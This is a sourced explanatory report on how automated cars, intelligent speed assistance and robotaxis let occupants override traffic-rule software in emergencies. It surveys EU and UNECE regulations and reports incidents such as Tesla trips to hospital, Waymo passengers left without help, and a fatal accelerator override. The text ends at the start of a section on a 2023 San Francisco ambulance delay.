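# Human control in automated vehicles when traffic-rule software conflicts with an emergency

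## How cars enforce traffic rules and what control the driver keeps

Many new cars have software that encourages or enforces compliance with traffic rules. In some cars it only sounds a warning when the driver exceeds the speed limit, and in others it reduces engine power. In a driverless taxi, it fully controls the car's speed, choice of lane and response to traffic lights. People in the car have little reason to object on most trips, but in an emergency someone may have an urgent reason to break a rule that the software enforces.

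Suppose a driver's passenger becomes gravely ill several miles from the hospital, on a clear road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, and the driver wants to go faster. In an older car the driver can press the pedal, whereas the people in a driverless taxi have no pedal to press. Several kinds of car fall between these two, and they resist the driver, or drive for the driver, to different degrees.

### The automation levels

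Engineers and regulators usually classify these cars using the six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers. The levels are based on who does which part of the driving. At Level 0, the human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly to avoid a crash. A Level 1 system continuously controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 system controls both, while the driver watches the road and supervises.

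From Level 3 upwards, the software does the whole driving task and is called an "automated driving system". A Level 3 system works only in certain conditions, and a person must be ready to take over when it signals. A Level 4 system also works only in certain conditions but needs no standby driver, because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 system would also need no standby driver and would work on any road that a competent human could drive.

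The automation level depends on which feature is on, so a car with a Level 3 feature operates at Level 0 when the driver has turned every feature off. Manufacturers advertise "Level 2+" and "Level 2++", but the standard does not allow fractional levels. These are Level 2 systems with more abilities, and the driver must still supervise them.

The standard's rules on disengagement are its most useful part for emergencies. At Levels 1 to 3, the software disengages immediately when the user asks, but at Levels 4 and 5 it may delay. The standard also excludes choosing a destination and when to travel from the driving task, so a passenger who cannot control the car's speed can still send it to a hospital.

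### Warnings, soft limits and hard limits

The levels reveal little about what happens at a speed limit. The technology that deals with this directly is intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which detects the limit and responds when the car exceeds it. ISA is an umbrella term. The European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe* lists four forms from which manufacturers may choose for new cars in the EU:

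- a visual signal, followed by a sound if the driver does not respond
- a visual signal, followed by a vibration
- an accelerator pedal that pushes gently back against the driver's foot
- a speed control function that gently slows the car

The two forms that end in a sound or a vibration are warnings. They don't change the car's speed, and the only consequence of ignoring them is annoyance. The other two are soft limits, which resist the driver but can be overridden at once by pressing the accelerator further. The European Transport Safety Council, which supports ISA, describes a strong version of speed control in *Intelligent Speed Assistance set for launch on all new EU vehicle types*. This version cuts engine power at the legal limit, but pressing the accelerator further restores it. Drivers can also switch off any of these systems for the rest of the journey. EU law requires both the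 override and the off switch.

A hard limit is one the driver cannot immediately override, however hard they press the accelerator. None of the four European forms is a hard limit. The distinction is easy to miss because people call both kinds "speed limiters", and much of the public worry about ISA concerns a hard limit, which the EU did not adopt.

Aviation has had both kinds of limit for decades. In *A Human Factors Perspective on Automated Driving* (Kyriakidis et al., 2017), which collected the views of twelve researchers, Neville Stanton compared the two large aircraft makers. Pilots can override the protective automation in a Boeing but not, under normal operation, in an Airbus. Stanton thought the Airbus arrangement protects pilots but can also cause problems, and he preferred automation that supports drivers to automation that replaces them. The comparison with cars is limited because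 a trained crew of two at altitude usually has more time to think than a frightened driver on a 40 mph road.

### The same journey in five cars

| Car | What the software does at 40 mph | What the people inside can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional car (Level 0) | Nothing | Speed up, pass a red light, stop, call an ambulance |
| Car with ISA | Warns, pushes back on the pedal or reduces power, depending on the model | Press harder, or switch ISA off for the journey; otherwise as in a conventional car |
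| Supervised Level 2 system | Drives at a speed that depends on the driver's settings, sometimes above the limit | Choose a faster setting, or take over at once and drive by hand |
| Level 3 system | Handles compliance with traffic rules, under a speed cap of its own; does not work on most ordinary 40 mph roads | Take over by steering, braking or accelerating, then drive by hand |
| Robotaxi (Level 4) | Generally keeps to the posted limit | Change the destination, ask the car to pull over, talk to company staff, call emergency services, get out once it stops |

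Drivers of conventional cars often speed without any emergency. Waymo's *Past the limit* (2023) found that vehicles in San Francisco and Phoenix were speeding as much as 47% of the time over ten days, though Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has an interest in that comparison. With ISA, the driver with the ill passenger feels a push from the pedal or hears a chime but can still go as fast as before. ISA acts only on speed, so it doesn't stop a driver from running a red light or entering a closed lane.

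Level 2 systems do not necessarily keep the car within the speed limit. According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a section of the owner's manual, the driver picks a speed profile. "Sloth" stays under the limit, "Standard" adjusts to the flow of traffic, and "Hurry" and "Mad Max" go faster still. The driver can cancel the system at any moment by braking, steering or pressing a button on the wheel. Pressing the button returns control without slowing the car, which matters to a driver in a hurry. Other makers allow smaller interventions. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, described a system whose drivers can nudge the car through difficult situations.

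A cabin camera in the Tesla checks that the driver is watching the road. A driver who keeps turning towards a sick passenger will get escalating warnings, and if the driver ignores them and does not resume steering, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. Stopping is probably the right response to an inattentive driver, but in an emergency it would delay getting the passenger to a hospital.

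Level 3 fits the example badly, because Level 3 systems have mostly worked in traffic jams, where a driver could seldom go much faster by hand. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) compared the three systems then on sale, from Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW. All three ran only on divided highways, at no more than about 40 mph. Mercedes-Benz later raised its limit in Germany to 95 km/h (59 mph), but S&P Global (2026), a market analyst, reported that BMW was discontinuing its system and expected Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from updated models. *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* (Dnistran) had already reported that Mercedes-Benz was withdrawing its system in the United States for the time being. The retreat may be temporary, since General Motors plans an eyes-off system for the 2028 Cadillac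 Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*), and Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in China and plans deliveries for 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

When a Level 3 system asks the driver to resume control, international rules give the driver at least ten seconds. Hua and colleagues found no agreed safe interval. Around seven seconds may be enough in some conditions, but drivers may need more than ten if an obstacle appears suddenly or they are absorbed in another activity. A driver who starts the takeover can regain control without this wait by steering, braking or accelerating, possibly before understanding the surrounding traffic. In either case, a driver who has spent the last minute attending to a sick passenger is poorly prepared to take over.

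A robotaxi has no human driver, only passengers. Sherwood News' *To speed or not to speed* reported that Waymo's policy is to follow the posted limit, though its cars may go slightly above it in some cases, such as when changing lanes. A spokesperson told CNBC that on freeways the cars may go a few miles an hour over the limit "for safety purposes in extraordinary circumstances", as quoted in eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides in the US* (2025). In both exceptions, the software or the company decides whether to exceed the limit. Not all robotaxis behave alike, and Sherwood News also found videos of Tesla's travelling five or more miles an hour over the limit.

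Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* confirms that passengers can change the destination in the app, so they can redirect the car to an emergency department. Waymo's *In-car features* describes a button that connects them to support staff and another that makes the car pull over where it finds a safe spot. Beyond these and the comfort settings, "All other controls are off-limits." Many of the cars still have a steering wheel, but InsideEVs' *‘Resisting The Urge’* explains that if a passenger interferes with it, the car stops the ride and alerts support. Passengers therefore cannot override the car's speed policy.

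### Three kinds of emergency

The ill passenger is an example of an emergency journey, a trip on which someone in the car needs to arrive quickly to avoid serious harm. Any time saved by speeding builds up over miles, so an override has to last for minutes, and one that worked only in short bursts would be of little use. Taking a few seconds to switch off ISA hardly affects the arrival time. Instead of speeding, people in the car, including robotaxi passengers, can also call an ambulance or arrange to meet one.

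At 40 mph a car covers about 18 metres a second, or nearly 180 metres in the ten seconds that a Level 3 system allows for a takeover. If a lorry drifts into the lane, the driver needs to override the software immediately with the pedals or steering wheel, perhaps for only two seconds. Using a menu or calling support staff would take too long. *Mandatory speed limiters set for UK cars ‘can be overridden’*, from the British motoring organisation RAC, reports that many motorists and road safety groups feared a speed limiter would stop drivers from accelerating out of danger. The European Commission replied that drivers can override ISA. This is true of a soft limit, but the driver has to know that pressing the accelerator harder works. Braking or steering is often the better escape, and ISA restricts neither. In a robotaxi, the software has to handle the hazard without the passengers' help.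 Some engineers propose ranking the rules so that the car may break a lower rule when that is the only way to keep a higher one.

A threat to the people in the car, such as a man blocking the road and trying the doors, calls for another kind of override. The car may be standing still, so higher speed often won't help. The people inside need the car to move off, perhaps through a red light or across a solid line, or they need a safe chance to get out. The driver of a conventional car can do any of this, as can a driver who takes over from a Level 2 or Level 3 system.

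Robotaxi passengers who are threatened depend on others for help. Waymo advises anyone who feels threatened to call 911, and warns on the same help page that the car "may remain stationary until police arrive". The pull-over button would stop the car when a frightened passenger wants it to drive away. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* fairly describes nearly all of the passengers' tools as indirect. Changing the destination or adding a stop alters the car's route but does not make it drive away from someone standing in front of it.

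Indirect tools also depend on how busy the staff are. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic signals that the remote assistance staff who advise them took longer than usual to answer, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo (2026) told the California regulator that passengers in a car that cannot proceed may decide for themselves to get out, although the company advises them to stay seated. A passenger under threat would be waiting for help from the same company.

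### Control, the feeling of control, and responsibility

SAE International avoids the word "control" where it can, because the word has different technical, legal and popular meanings, and because "the driver does not have control" may wrongly suggest that no human has any authority left. In discussions of automated vehicles, the word often covers three separate questions.

Actual control is what the design lets a person make the car do, while perceived control is how far the person feels able to determine what it does. A driver who does not know that a firm press overrides ISA has more control than they perceive. Drivers can also perceive more control than they have. Stanton warned of drivers whose understanding of the situation is at odds with reality, and pointed to Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its pilots did not realise that the flight computer had changed mode, and because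 the Airbus controls give no feedback, each was unaware that the other was also making inputs. In an emergency, an override therefore helps only people who know about it and can find it under stress.

Responsibility concerns who answers for what the car does, and it need not follow either of the others. In Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* (2026), the site's editor describes a drive in Quebec on the "Standard" profile. The car reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, and the police fined the driver, who accepted the penalty. The editor complained that Tesla had removed a setting that let drivers choose exactly how far over the limit the car might go. The driver still had actual control, since a tap on the brake would have ended the speeding, but had lost a convenient way of using it. Tesla's description of another version of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* does include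 a speed offset, next to a warning that the driver is responsible for the vehicle's speed at all times.

At Level 3, responsibility can shift between the manufacturer and the driver during a trip. S&P Global says manufacturers are liable at Level 3 and above. This is a fair summary of the industry's position, but the SAE levels are technical categories and do not decide legal questions. Mercedes-Benz tells owners that they become responsible again for driving safely and obeying traffic rules as soon as they steer, accelerate or brake. However, depending on how firmly the driver intervenes, the system may switch off or may only prompt the driver to take control. A driver who accelerates to help a sick passenger may therefore be responsible for the car's speed shortly before the system switches off. Philosophers and engineers who write about meaningful human control are concerned with such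 mismatches between responsibility and control. Their standard requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that a responsible person can be identified for what it does.

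## What vehicle regulations say about overriding the car

Before a manufacturer can sell a new car model in the EU, an authority has to approve it against technical regulations. These regulations bind manufacturers and specify what a driver must be able to make the car do, while national traffic law determines whether the driver is allowed to do it. The regulations are therefore strong evidence of which controls an approved car has, but weak evidence of whether a driver would manage to use them in an emergency.

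### Intelligent speed assistance

The driver's ability to exceed the limit depends on one clause of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), the law that made ISA compulsory. Under this clause, ISA "shall not affect the possibility, for the drivers, of exceeding" the speed that the system prompts, so a system that prevented drivers from exceeding that speed would breach the regulation. The EU has amended the regulation nine times, most recently in June 2025, but the clause is unchanged in the consolidated text of August 2, 2026.

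*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (European Commission, 2021) contains the detailed requirements. The Commission's consolidated version dates from September 2023, but the figures below come from the original. An accelerator pedal that pushes back legally counts as a warning because the push changes how the pedal feels without changing what the engine does.

All the warnings are short. In the version with a light and a sound, the light starts flashing within 1.5 seconds of the car exceeding the speed limit. The sound follows after six seconds if the driver is barely over the limit, or after three seconds at 30% over, and can last at most five seconds. A pedal that vibrates or stiffens after a light may do so for at most 12 seconds, and one that stiffens without a light may do so for at most 20. The Commission capped the warnings to avoid annoying drivers, but the caps also help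 in an emergency. A driver who holds a steady 55 mph on the 40 mph road to the hospital would hear at most five seconds of sound. The warning need not sound again until something changes, such as the car entering a lower limit.

Speed control is more intrusive. It starts to cut engine power within 1.5 seconds of the car exceeding the speed limit. In passenger cars it may also brake, as long as the car slows by no more than about 11 km/h per second. Manufacturers may not make flooring the accelerator the only way to override it, though drivers can choose that stricter setting themselves.

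The override lasts until the car slows to the limit, the limit drops, or the driver takes their foot off the accelerator for more than six seconds. On an open road, one firm press could therefore override speed control for the whole trip. In town, speed control would return at every queue and red light, and the driver would have to override it again. The EU does not cap the number of overrides, but some US laws do for convicted speeders.

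Drivers can avoid the repeated pressing by switching ISA off. They must be able to turn off the whole system, or only its warnings or speed control, and the system comes back on the next time someone starts the car. Manufacturers may delay this until the driver's door has been opened, so that restarting after a brief stop need not turn the system back on. The European Commission set no limit on the number of steps for switching off, only requiring that switching back on take no more steps than switching off, so a manufacturer could put the control several menus deep. In one approval test, technicians turn the system off, drive past a speed limit sign too fast and check that no warning follows. The test does not measure how long a frightened driver would take to find the control.

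Drivers also need an override because the software can be wrong about the limit. On a test drive of about 400 km, the system must identify the right limit over at least 90% of the distance, and over at least 80% on each of three road types, so a car could pass after being wrong for about 40 km. Signs that the system misses behind foliage or in fog or heavy rain do not count against it. Manufacturers must maintain this accuracy for 14 years, but they may charge for map updates after seven.

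In the recitals, which set out its reasons, the Commission said that drivers remain responsible for obeying the speed limit because signs can be missing, damaged or ambiguous. It did not mention medical emergencies or escapes from danger. The override works equally well for a driver in an emergency, but the official case for the driver's authority depends largely on unreliable detection and would weaken if detection became nearly perfect.

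Manufacturers report the share of driving time or distance with intelligent speed assistance (ISA) on, off or overridden, and authorities combine these figures before sending them to the Commission. ISA must not keep records of individual speeding incidents beyond what it needs to work or what other EU vehicle rules require. The combined figures could show how often drivers override the system, but not whether any of them did so in an emergency.

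### Supervised assistance

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems. It comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle forum, WP.29, writes rules that the EU and many other countries apply. The original version took effect on September 22, 2024. The Council of the EU listed changes to it, and to the Level 3 rules in Regulation 157, among the proposals for WP.29's June 2026 meeting. The clauses described here predate that meeting.

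Manufacturers must design the system to follow national traffic rules in any manoeuvre it starts itself. When the driver starts a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, the system assists without ensuring that the manoeuvre is legal. The system must not begin the manoeuvre if it detects a risk of collision, but the driver can still change lanes by hand. UNECE accepted that full compliance may be unachievable because traffic rules are complex and vary between countries, and it relied on the driver to comply where the system can't.

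The speed rules are tighter. The system determines the road's speed limit and displays it. The text allows the driver to set a higher maximum, up to the highest limit in that country, and the car must then show a visual signal when it exceeds the local limit. When the car enters a zone with a lower limit, the maximum drops to match, although manufacturers may let the driver confirm or reject each change first. Drivers may not set a standing margin, such as 10 km/h over every limit. This appears to rule out the kind of speed offset Tesla describes for one version of its system.

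On an emergency journey, the driver could keep the system on above the limit but might have to raise the maximum again after each change. Driving by hand would usually be simpler, and UNECE made it easy to do so. The driver must be able to override the system or switch it off at any time:

- Accelerating harder than the system does overrides its speed control, which resumes at the current maximum when the driver eases off.
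- Braking harder than the system does ends speed assistance until the driver turns it back on.
- Steering must override the system with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about what it takes to lift a 5 kg bag.

None of the override clauses allows the system to resist the driver. Emergency braking, a separate function, stays active in the background.

These powers are meant for a driver who is watching the road. If the driver turns to look at a sick passenger, the car must give a warning within five seconds and a stronger one within another three. Within five more seconds, it must instruct the driver to take control. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin stopping no later than ten seconds after the first stronger warning, which is at most 18 seconds after the driver looked away. At 40 mph, it travels about 320 metres in that time. Manufacturers may design the car to react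 sooner.

Regulation 171 also requires manufacturers to explain, free of charge, how to override the system. UNECE conceded that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand the explanation. A car can therefore meet every requirement even if its owner never learns how to override the system.

### Level 3 systems

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for automated lane keeping, a kind of Level 3 system. The United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The version in force from January 2023 allows these systems to drive at up to 130 km/h (81 mph) on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

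The software must comply with the traffic rules of the country where the car is driving. It may leave its lane for certain purposes, such as avoiding a collision, getting around an obstacle or making way for an ambulance. Sensors can detect all of these events on the road. UNECE made no similar allowance for leaving the lane because a passenger is sick.

The introduction to Regulation 157 states that the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed clauses are more restrictive. If the driver brakes harder than the system, that must override its speed control. Steering must also override the system once the driver has applied enough force for long enough, and the threshold depends on whether the driver seems attentive. The rule for the accelerator is weaker, since pressing it "may" override the system but must not cause the system to breach the regulation, including its duty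 to obey traffic rules.

A driver cannot keep a Level 3 system on and make it speed. If the driver presses the accelerator without holding the wheel, the system issues a takeover request and keeps driving. If the driver holds the wheel and overrides the system with the accelerator, it switches off and the driver can go as fast as in any other car. The car must also have a dedicated off switch that is protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) may switch itself off while the Level 3 system controls the speed, but its rules apply again once the driver takes over.

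UNECE also allowed the system to resist the driver in two situations. If the system detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, it may reduce or suppress the input's effect on any control. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may delay switching off until the danger has passed. This delay is an exception to the principle in SAE International's standard that Level 3 software disengages immediately when the user asks. A collision counts as imminent if the car could not avoid it by braking at less than 5 m/s², which is fairly hard braking. After a severe failure, manufacturers may handle overrides in other ways, but they must declare these methods and an independent technical service must assess them.

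Suppressing the driver's steering would often be the right response. A driver who looks up from a film and swerves towards a lorry in the next lane is better off if the car does not follow the steering input. The difficult case is a driver who has seen something the sensors have missed. If a driver steers towards the barrier to avoid debris falling from a bridge, and the system detects the barrier but not the debris, it may lawfully suppress the steering, because the clause depends on what the system detects, not on why the driver acted. But the clause permits suppression without requiring it, so a manufacturer could build a Level 3 car that always accepts the driver's input, and readers cannot tell from the regulation what any particular model does.

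### Time to take over

Regulation 157 sets a timetable for the opposite case, in which the system needs the driver to take over. The system issues a takeover request, officially a "transition demand", and must make the request more insistent within four seconds. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting its stopping manoeuvre. The driver can take over at any point, including while the car is stopping.

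At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds. If it then slows at 4 m/s², the normal maximum for this manoeuvre, it needs another nine seconds and about 160 metres to stop. For a foreseeable event such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event.

The driver does not always get ten seconds, because the car may begin to stop at once after a severe failure, such as a loss of electrical power or a burst tyre.

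Helping the passenger can start this sequence. Under UNECE's rules, the system must issue a takeover request if the driver unfastens the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. A parent who unbuckles to reach a choking child in the back therefore has about ten seconds before the car may begin stopping. The parent may want the car to stop, but it might not stop in a good place. If it cannot change lanes during the manoeuvre, it stops in its own lane with its hazard lights on. The system then switches off, and the driver cannot use it again without restarting the car.

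### Where the driver's last word ends

| | ISA | Level 2 (Regulation 171) | Level 3 (Regulation 157) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going above the speed limit | Always possible | Possible with the system on, within the national maximum, or by pressing the accelerator | Possible only after the driver ends automated driving |
| Pressing the accelerator | Must override speed control | Must override speed control | May override speed control |
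| Turning the wheel | ISA has no effect on steering | Must override, at 50 newtons or less | Must override, above a threshold that the manufacturer sets |
| Resisting the driver's input | Soft resistance only | No provision in the override clauses | Allowed if the input is about to cause a collision |
| Switching off | At the driver's choice | At any time | At the driver's choice, but the system may delay it during an emergency manoeuvre |

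In all three kinds of car, a driver willing to drive by hand can exceed the speed limit for as long as the emergency lasts. The driver of a Level 3 car loses final authority when the software detects that the driver is about to hit something. The driver of an ordinary car keeps more authority in that situation, because the European Union requires that drivers be able to override both emergency braking and emergency lane keeping.

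This difference matters little on an emergency journey, since a Level 3 driver can take over and then speed. It matters more in a sudden hazard, where the driver has a second or two and the software may select a different manoeuvre from the one the driver thinks safest. It could also matter to a driver under threat. UNECE's definition of an imminent collision covers any road user, and the clause contains no exception for self-defence, so a system could suppress the accelerator when a driver tries to force a way past an attacker standing in front of the car. This would be rare on the roads where Level 3 systems work, and most people would want pedestrians to have this protection.

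### The new regulation on automated driving systems

For a robotaxi, the question is what the software itself may do. WP.29 adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the regulation as number 185 and records late changes to its requirements on fallback, or what happens when the system can no longer continue driving.

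The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on July 30. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that reject it or choose not to apply it yet. The European Union already has separate approval rules for some fully automated vehicles, including those that carry passengers within a predefined area.

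Manufacturers will have to show that their systems comply with traffic rules and perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They will do so mainly through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe a regulation that relies more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the driving requirements in a parallel draft for countries outside this approval system as general, with no numerical targets. Regulation 157, by contrast, sets specific figures, such as ten seconds and 5 m/s².

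It is uncertain how many exceptions to traffic rules this approach will allow. A competent human driver would cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, and many would speed for a passenger who had stopped breathing. Crossing the line is easier to defend in a safety case, because the car's sensors can detect the lorry and check that the other lane is clear. To defend speeding, a manufacturer would have to show that the system could recognise a real medical emergency and that arriving sooner justified the added danger to other road users.

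Official guidance may eventually settle this. In September 2026, WP.29's experts were still revising their document on how to interpret the new rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They expect at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to a later GlobalAutoRegs entry. Individual countries may act sooner, and Britain has already consulted on speeding by automated cars.

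The rules will take longer to reach the United States, home of the Waymo and Tesla robotaxis. The country takes part through a separate 1998 agreement, under which countries decide how to bring a global regulation into their own law. The road safety regulator NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft in January 2026. Its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start incorporating all or part of an adopted text, but may instead give notice that it cannot. The draft includes provisions on safe interaction between users and the automated system. These will bind robotaxi companies operating in the United States only if the government writes them into its own rules.

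## Case reports of emergency journeys and blocked ambulances

Few published reports describe a medical emergency inside a car that was driving itself, and in the best-known cases the car reached the hospital. Reports of driverless cars blocking ambulances are much more common. Officials in San Francisco and Austin have logged more than 300 incidents with driverless cars since 2022, although many did not involve emergency crews.

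### Hospital journeys

At about 3:50 a.m. on November 15, 2025, a man was travelling from Atlanta to Birmingham, Alabama, with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) switched on when he developed severe chest pain. He called his son, Jack Brandt, an authorised user of the car who could change its destination through Tesla's app. Brandt redirected the car to a hospital in Carrollton, Georgia, and the family alerted the emergency department. EVXL's *Tesla FSD v14 Drove a Man to the ER*, an article on an electric-car news site that draws on Brandt's post on X, reports that the car had already passed the Carrollton exit. It left the highway at the next exit, turned back and stopped outside the emergency entrance. The father had suffered a major heart attack, with three arteries needing immediate treatment, and he survived.

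The father wanted to go faster, and EVXL reports that he managed to select "Mad Max", the software's fastest speed profile, which can reach 85 mph on highways. NHTSA had begun investigating that profile the month before, after reports of routine speeding. Tesla's own account, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Navigates to Safety in a Medical Emergency* (2026), leaves out the choice of speed.

The two accounts also differ on how much the car mattered. According to EVXL, doctors told the family that the father would have died if he had pulled over and waited for an ambulance. Tesla says only that the rerouting "likely helped save the man's life", and on the same page advises anyone with heart attack symptoms to pull over, stop and call 911. Neither account quotes a doctor by name.

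The timing is also uncertain. A screenshot the son shared shows the car 9.4 miles from the hospital at 4:31 a.m., about 40 minutes after the phone call, and neither account explains what happened in between. An ambulance called at 3:50 might have reached the father before he reached the hospital, with a crew who could start treatment, but it might have taken longer on a rural stretch of highway at that hour.

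Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, so the father was still supposed to watch the road. EVXL describes him as barely able to stay conscious. The car is meant to stop when a driver stays inattentive, which would have left the father miles from help, but it kept going. He may have looked at the road often enough, or the cabin camera may have misjudged him.

The reports of two earlier Tesla journeys are less detailed. In 2016, Joshua Neally, a lawyer in Missouri, had a pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung) while driving home. According to Brady's *Self-driving Tesla Model X rushes owner to hospital*, the car "reportedly" covered 20 miles on Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance system. Neally then took over and parked because Autopilot could not drive through towns. In 2024, MaxPaul Franklin, a producer in North Carolina, became severely dehydrated and had dangerously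 high blood sugar after an insulin pump malfunctioned. Franklin also had a mild heart attack. Bleakley's *Autonomous EV saves man* quotes Franklin's post on X, which said the car drove the 13 miles to the emergency room "without any intervention". Neither article gives the car's speed or mentions a conflict over it, although Brady's headline uses the word "rushes".

In all three Tesla cases, the main benefit was that the car could steer for someone too ill to drive well. Someone as ill as Brandt's father could have done little more than stop an ordinary car. The software gave him and his son more control over where the car went, and the speed profile added a little to that control.

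A robotaxi passenger cannot choose a speed profile. On December 8, 2025, a woman on her way to a University of California, San Francisco hospital gave birth in a Waymo. According to *A San Francisco woman just gave birth in a Waymo robotaxi* (Har, 2025), the company's support staff detected "unusual activity" in the car, called the passenger and alerted 911. Emergency services had not reached the car by the time it arrived at the hospital.

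Nearly all of this account comes from Waymo. A hospital spokesperson confirmed that the mother and child had arrived but said the mother was not available for interviews, and Waymo declined to explain how its staff knew something was wrong. Nobody has published the length of the trip, the time of the 911 call or whether the mother wanted the car to hurry. The car arrived first, but it was already on its way when staff called for help. An ambulance crew who met the car could have assisted with the birth. The birth is not evidence that the speed limit caused a harmful delay, since babies are sometimes born in cars with human drivers too.

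### Riders who do not respond

A taxi driver can turn round and shake a silent passenger, but Waymo's remote staff can only look through the interior cameras and speak through the car's speakers. If the passenger does not answer, company protocols often require staff to call 911, and ambulance crews then have to treat the call as a serious emergency. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) reports that Austin's emergency services, which call these cases "sleepers", recorded 99 of them in Waymo's first nine months in the city, or about one every three days.

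Ditto Kasendar, a designer in Los Angeles, fell asleep on a six-minute ride home from a birthday party. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him, then called 911. He woke when firefighters opened the door, nearly an hour after the trip had ended. The delay did no harm, but the staff could not have known he was only asleep. If he had suffered a stroke, he would have gone most of an hour without treatment, a far longer delay than a speed limit could cause on a six-minute trip.

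Calling 911 sooner would shorten that delay for the few passengers who are ill, but it would also send more crews to people who are asleep. City officials already see false alarms as a burden. A fee proposed in San Francisco would charge robotaxi companies for false emergency reports and for obstructing crews.

### Passengers delayed or exposed by a rule

No news report has surfaced of a confirmed case in which a car delayed a patient because it would not exceed a speed limit or break another traffic rule. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because passengers may have complained to a company, a regulator or an online forum without any journalist noticing. A passenger whose robotaxi kept to 25 mph all the way to the hospital might also never learn whether the delay affected the patient.

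*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) summarises Sherman Watson's interview with the *San Francisco Chronicle* about being trapped in a Waymo robotaxi during an attack. Late one night in May 2026, two people attacked the car in San Francisco's Marina district while Watson was in the front passenger seat. For about ten minutes, he could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car, while the attackers shattered the windscreen. He thought his life was in danger.

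Watson's account supports the concern that robotaxi passengers under threat have only indirect tools, but it does not establish that a traffic rule kept the car still. The software may have stopped because people were standing close to the car, or the attackers may have damaged its sensors. Video from the car might show why it stopped, but Waymo refused to release it to Watson, citing the lack of a proper legal justification. The police classified the attack as "malicious mischief" and, according to Barmann, cannot seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wants to press charges.

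A robotaxi can also take a passenger towards danger. A man who tracks incidents involving automated vehicles told CBS News that a Waymo in Atlanta drove past emergency vehicles and into an active crime scene with a passenger on board. Strictly obeying traffic rules would probably have protected the passenger, because crews at such scenes normally direct traffic away.

Published anecdotes about sudden hazards tend to favour the software. EVXL mentions a Tesla Cybertruck owner in New Mexico who credited the software with avoiding a head-on collision in January 2026, when an oncoming pickup crossed the centre line at 75 mph. This is again an owner's story, and it shows only that the owner saw no need to override the software on that occasion.

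### An override that killed someone

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph, crossed a lawn and broke through the brick wall of a house. It killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room. The driver told police that the self-driving software had been on. Condon (2026) reports in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* that the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

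The override worked as Tesla designed it. A firm press on the accelerator took priority over the speed the software had chosen, whatever the driver's reason. A parent with a choking child would want this response, but a driver who pressed the accelerator by mistake would get it too. Condon gives no reason for the driver's action and mentions no emergency. The European form of ISA, a soft limit, would not have stopped him either. A hard limit would have kept the car to the speed of a residential street, but it would also prevent a driver with a good reason from overriding it.

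There is a confirmed case of harm from an override and none from a refusal, but this does not show that only overrides kill people, because harm from a refusal would be harder to detect. When a car crashes into a living room at 70 mph, police and federal investigators examine the crash and reporters cover it. When a patient reaches an emergency department four minutes late, no record shows that the car's speed policy played a part. The crash does establish that a soft limit can lead to harm, including to people outside the car.

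### San Francisco, August 2023

Ambulance delays are better documented because witnesses, emergency crews and cameras are usually present. On the night of August 14, 2023, a city bus struck a pedestrian, Sammy Davis, in San Francisco. An ambulance took him to hospital, where he died. Three driverless cars belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, were caught in the traffic at the scene. California regulators had approved round-the-clock robotaxi service in the city four days earlier.

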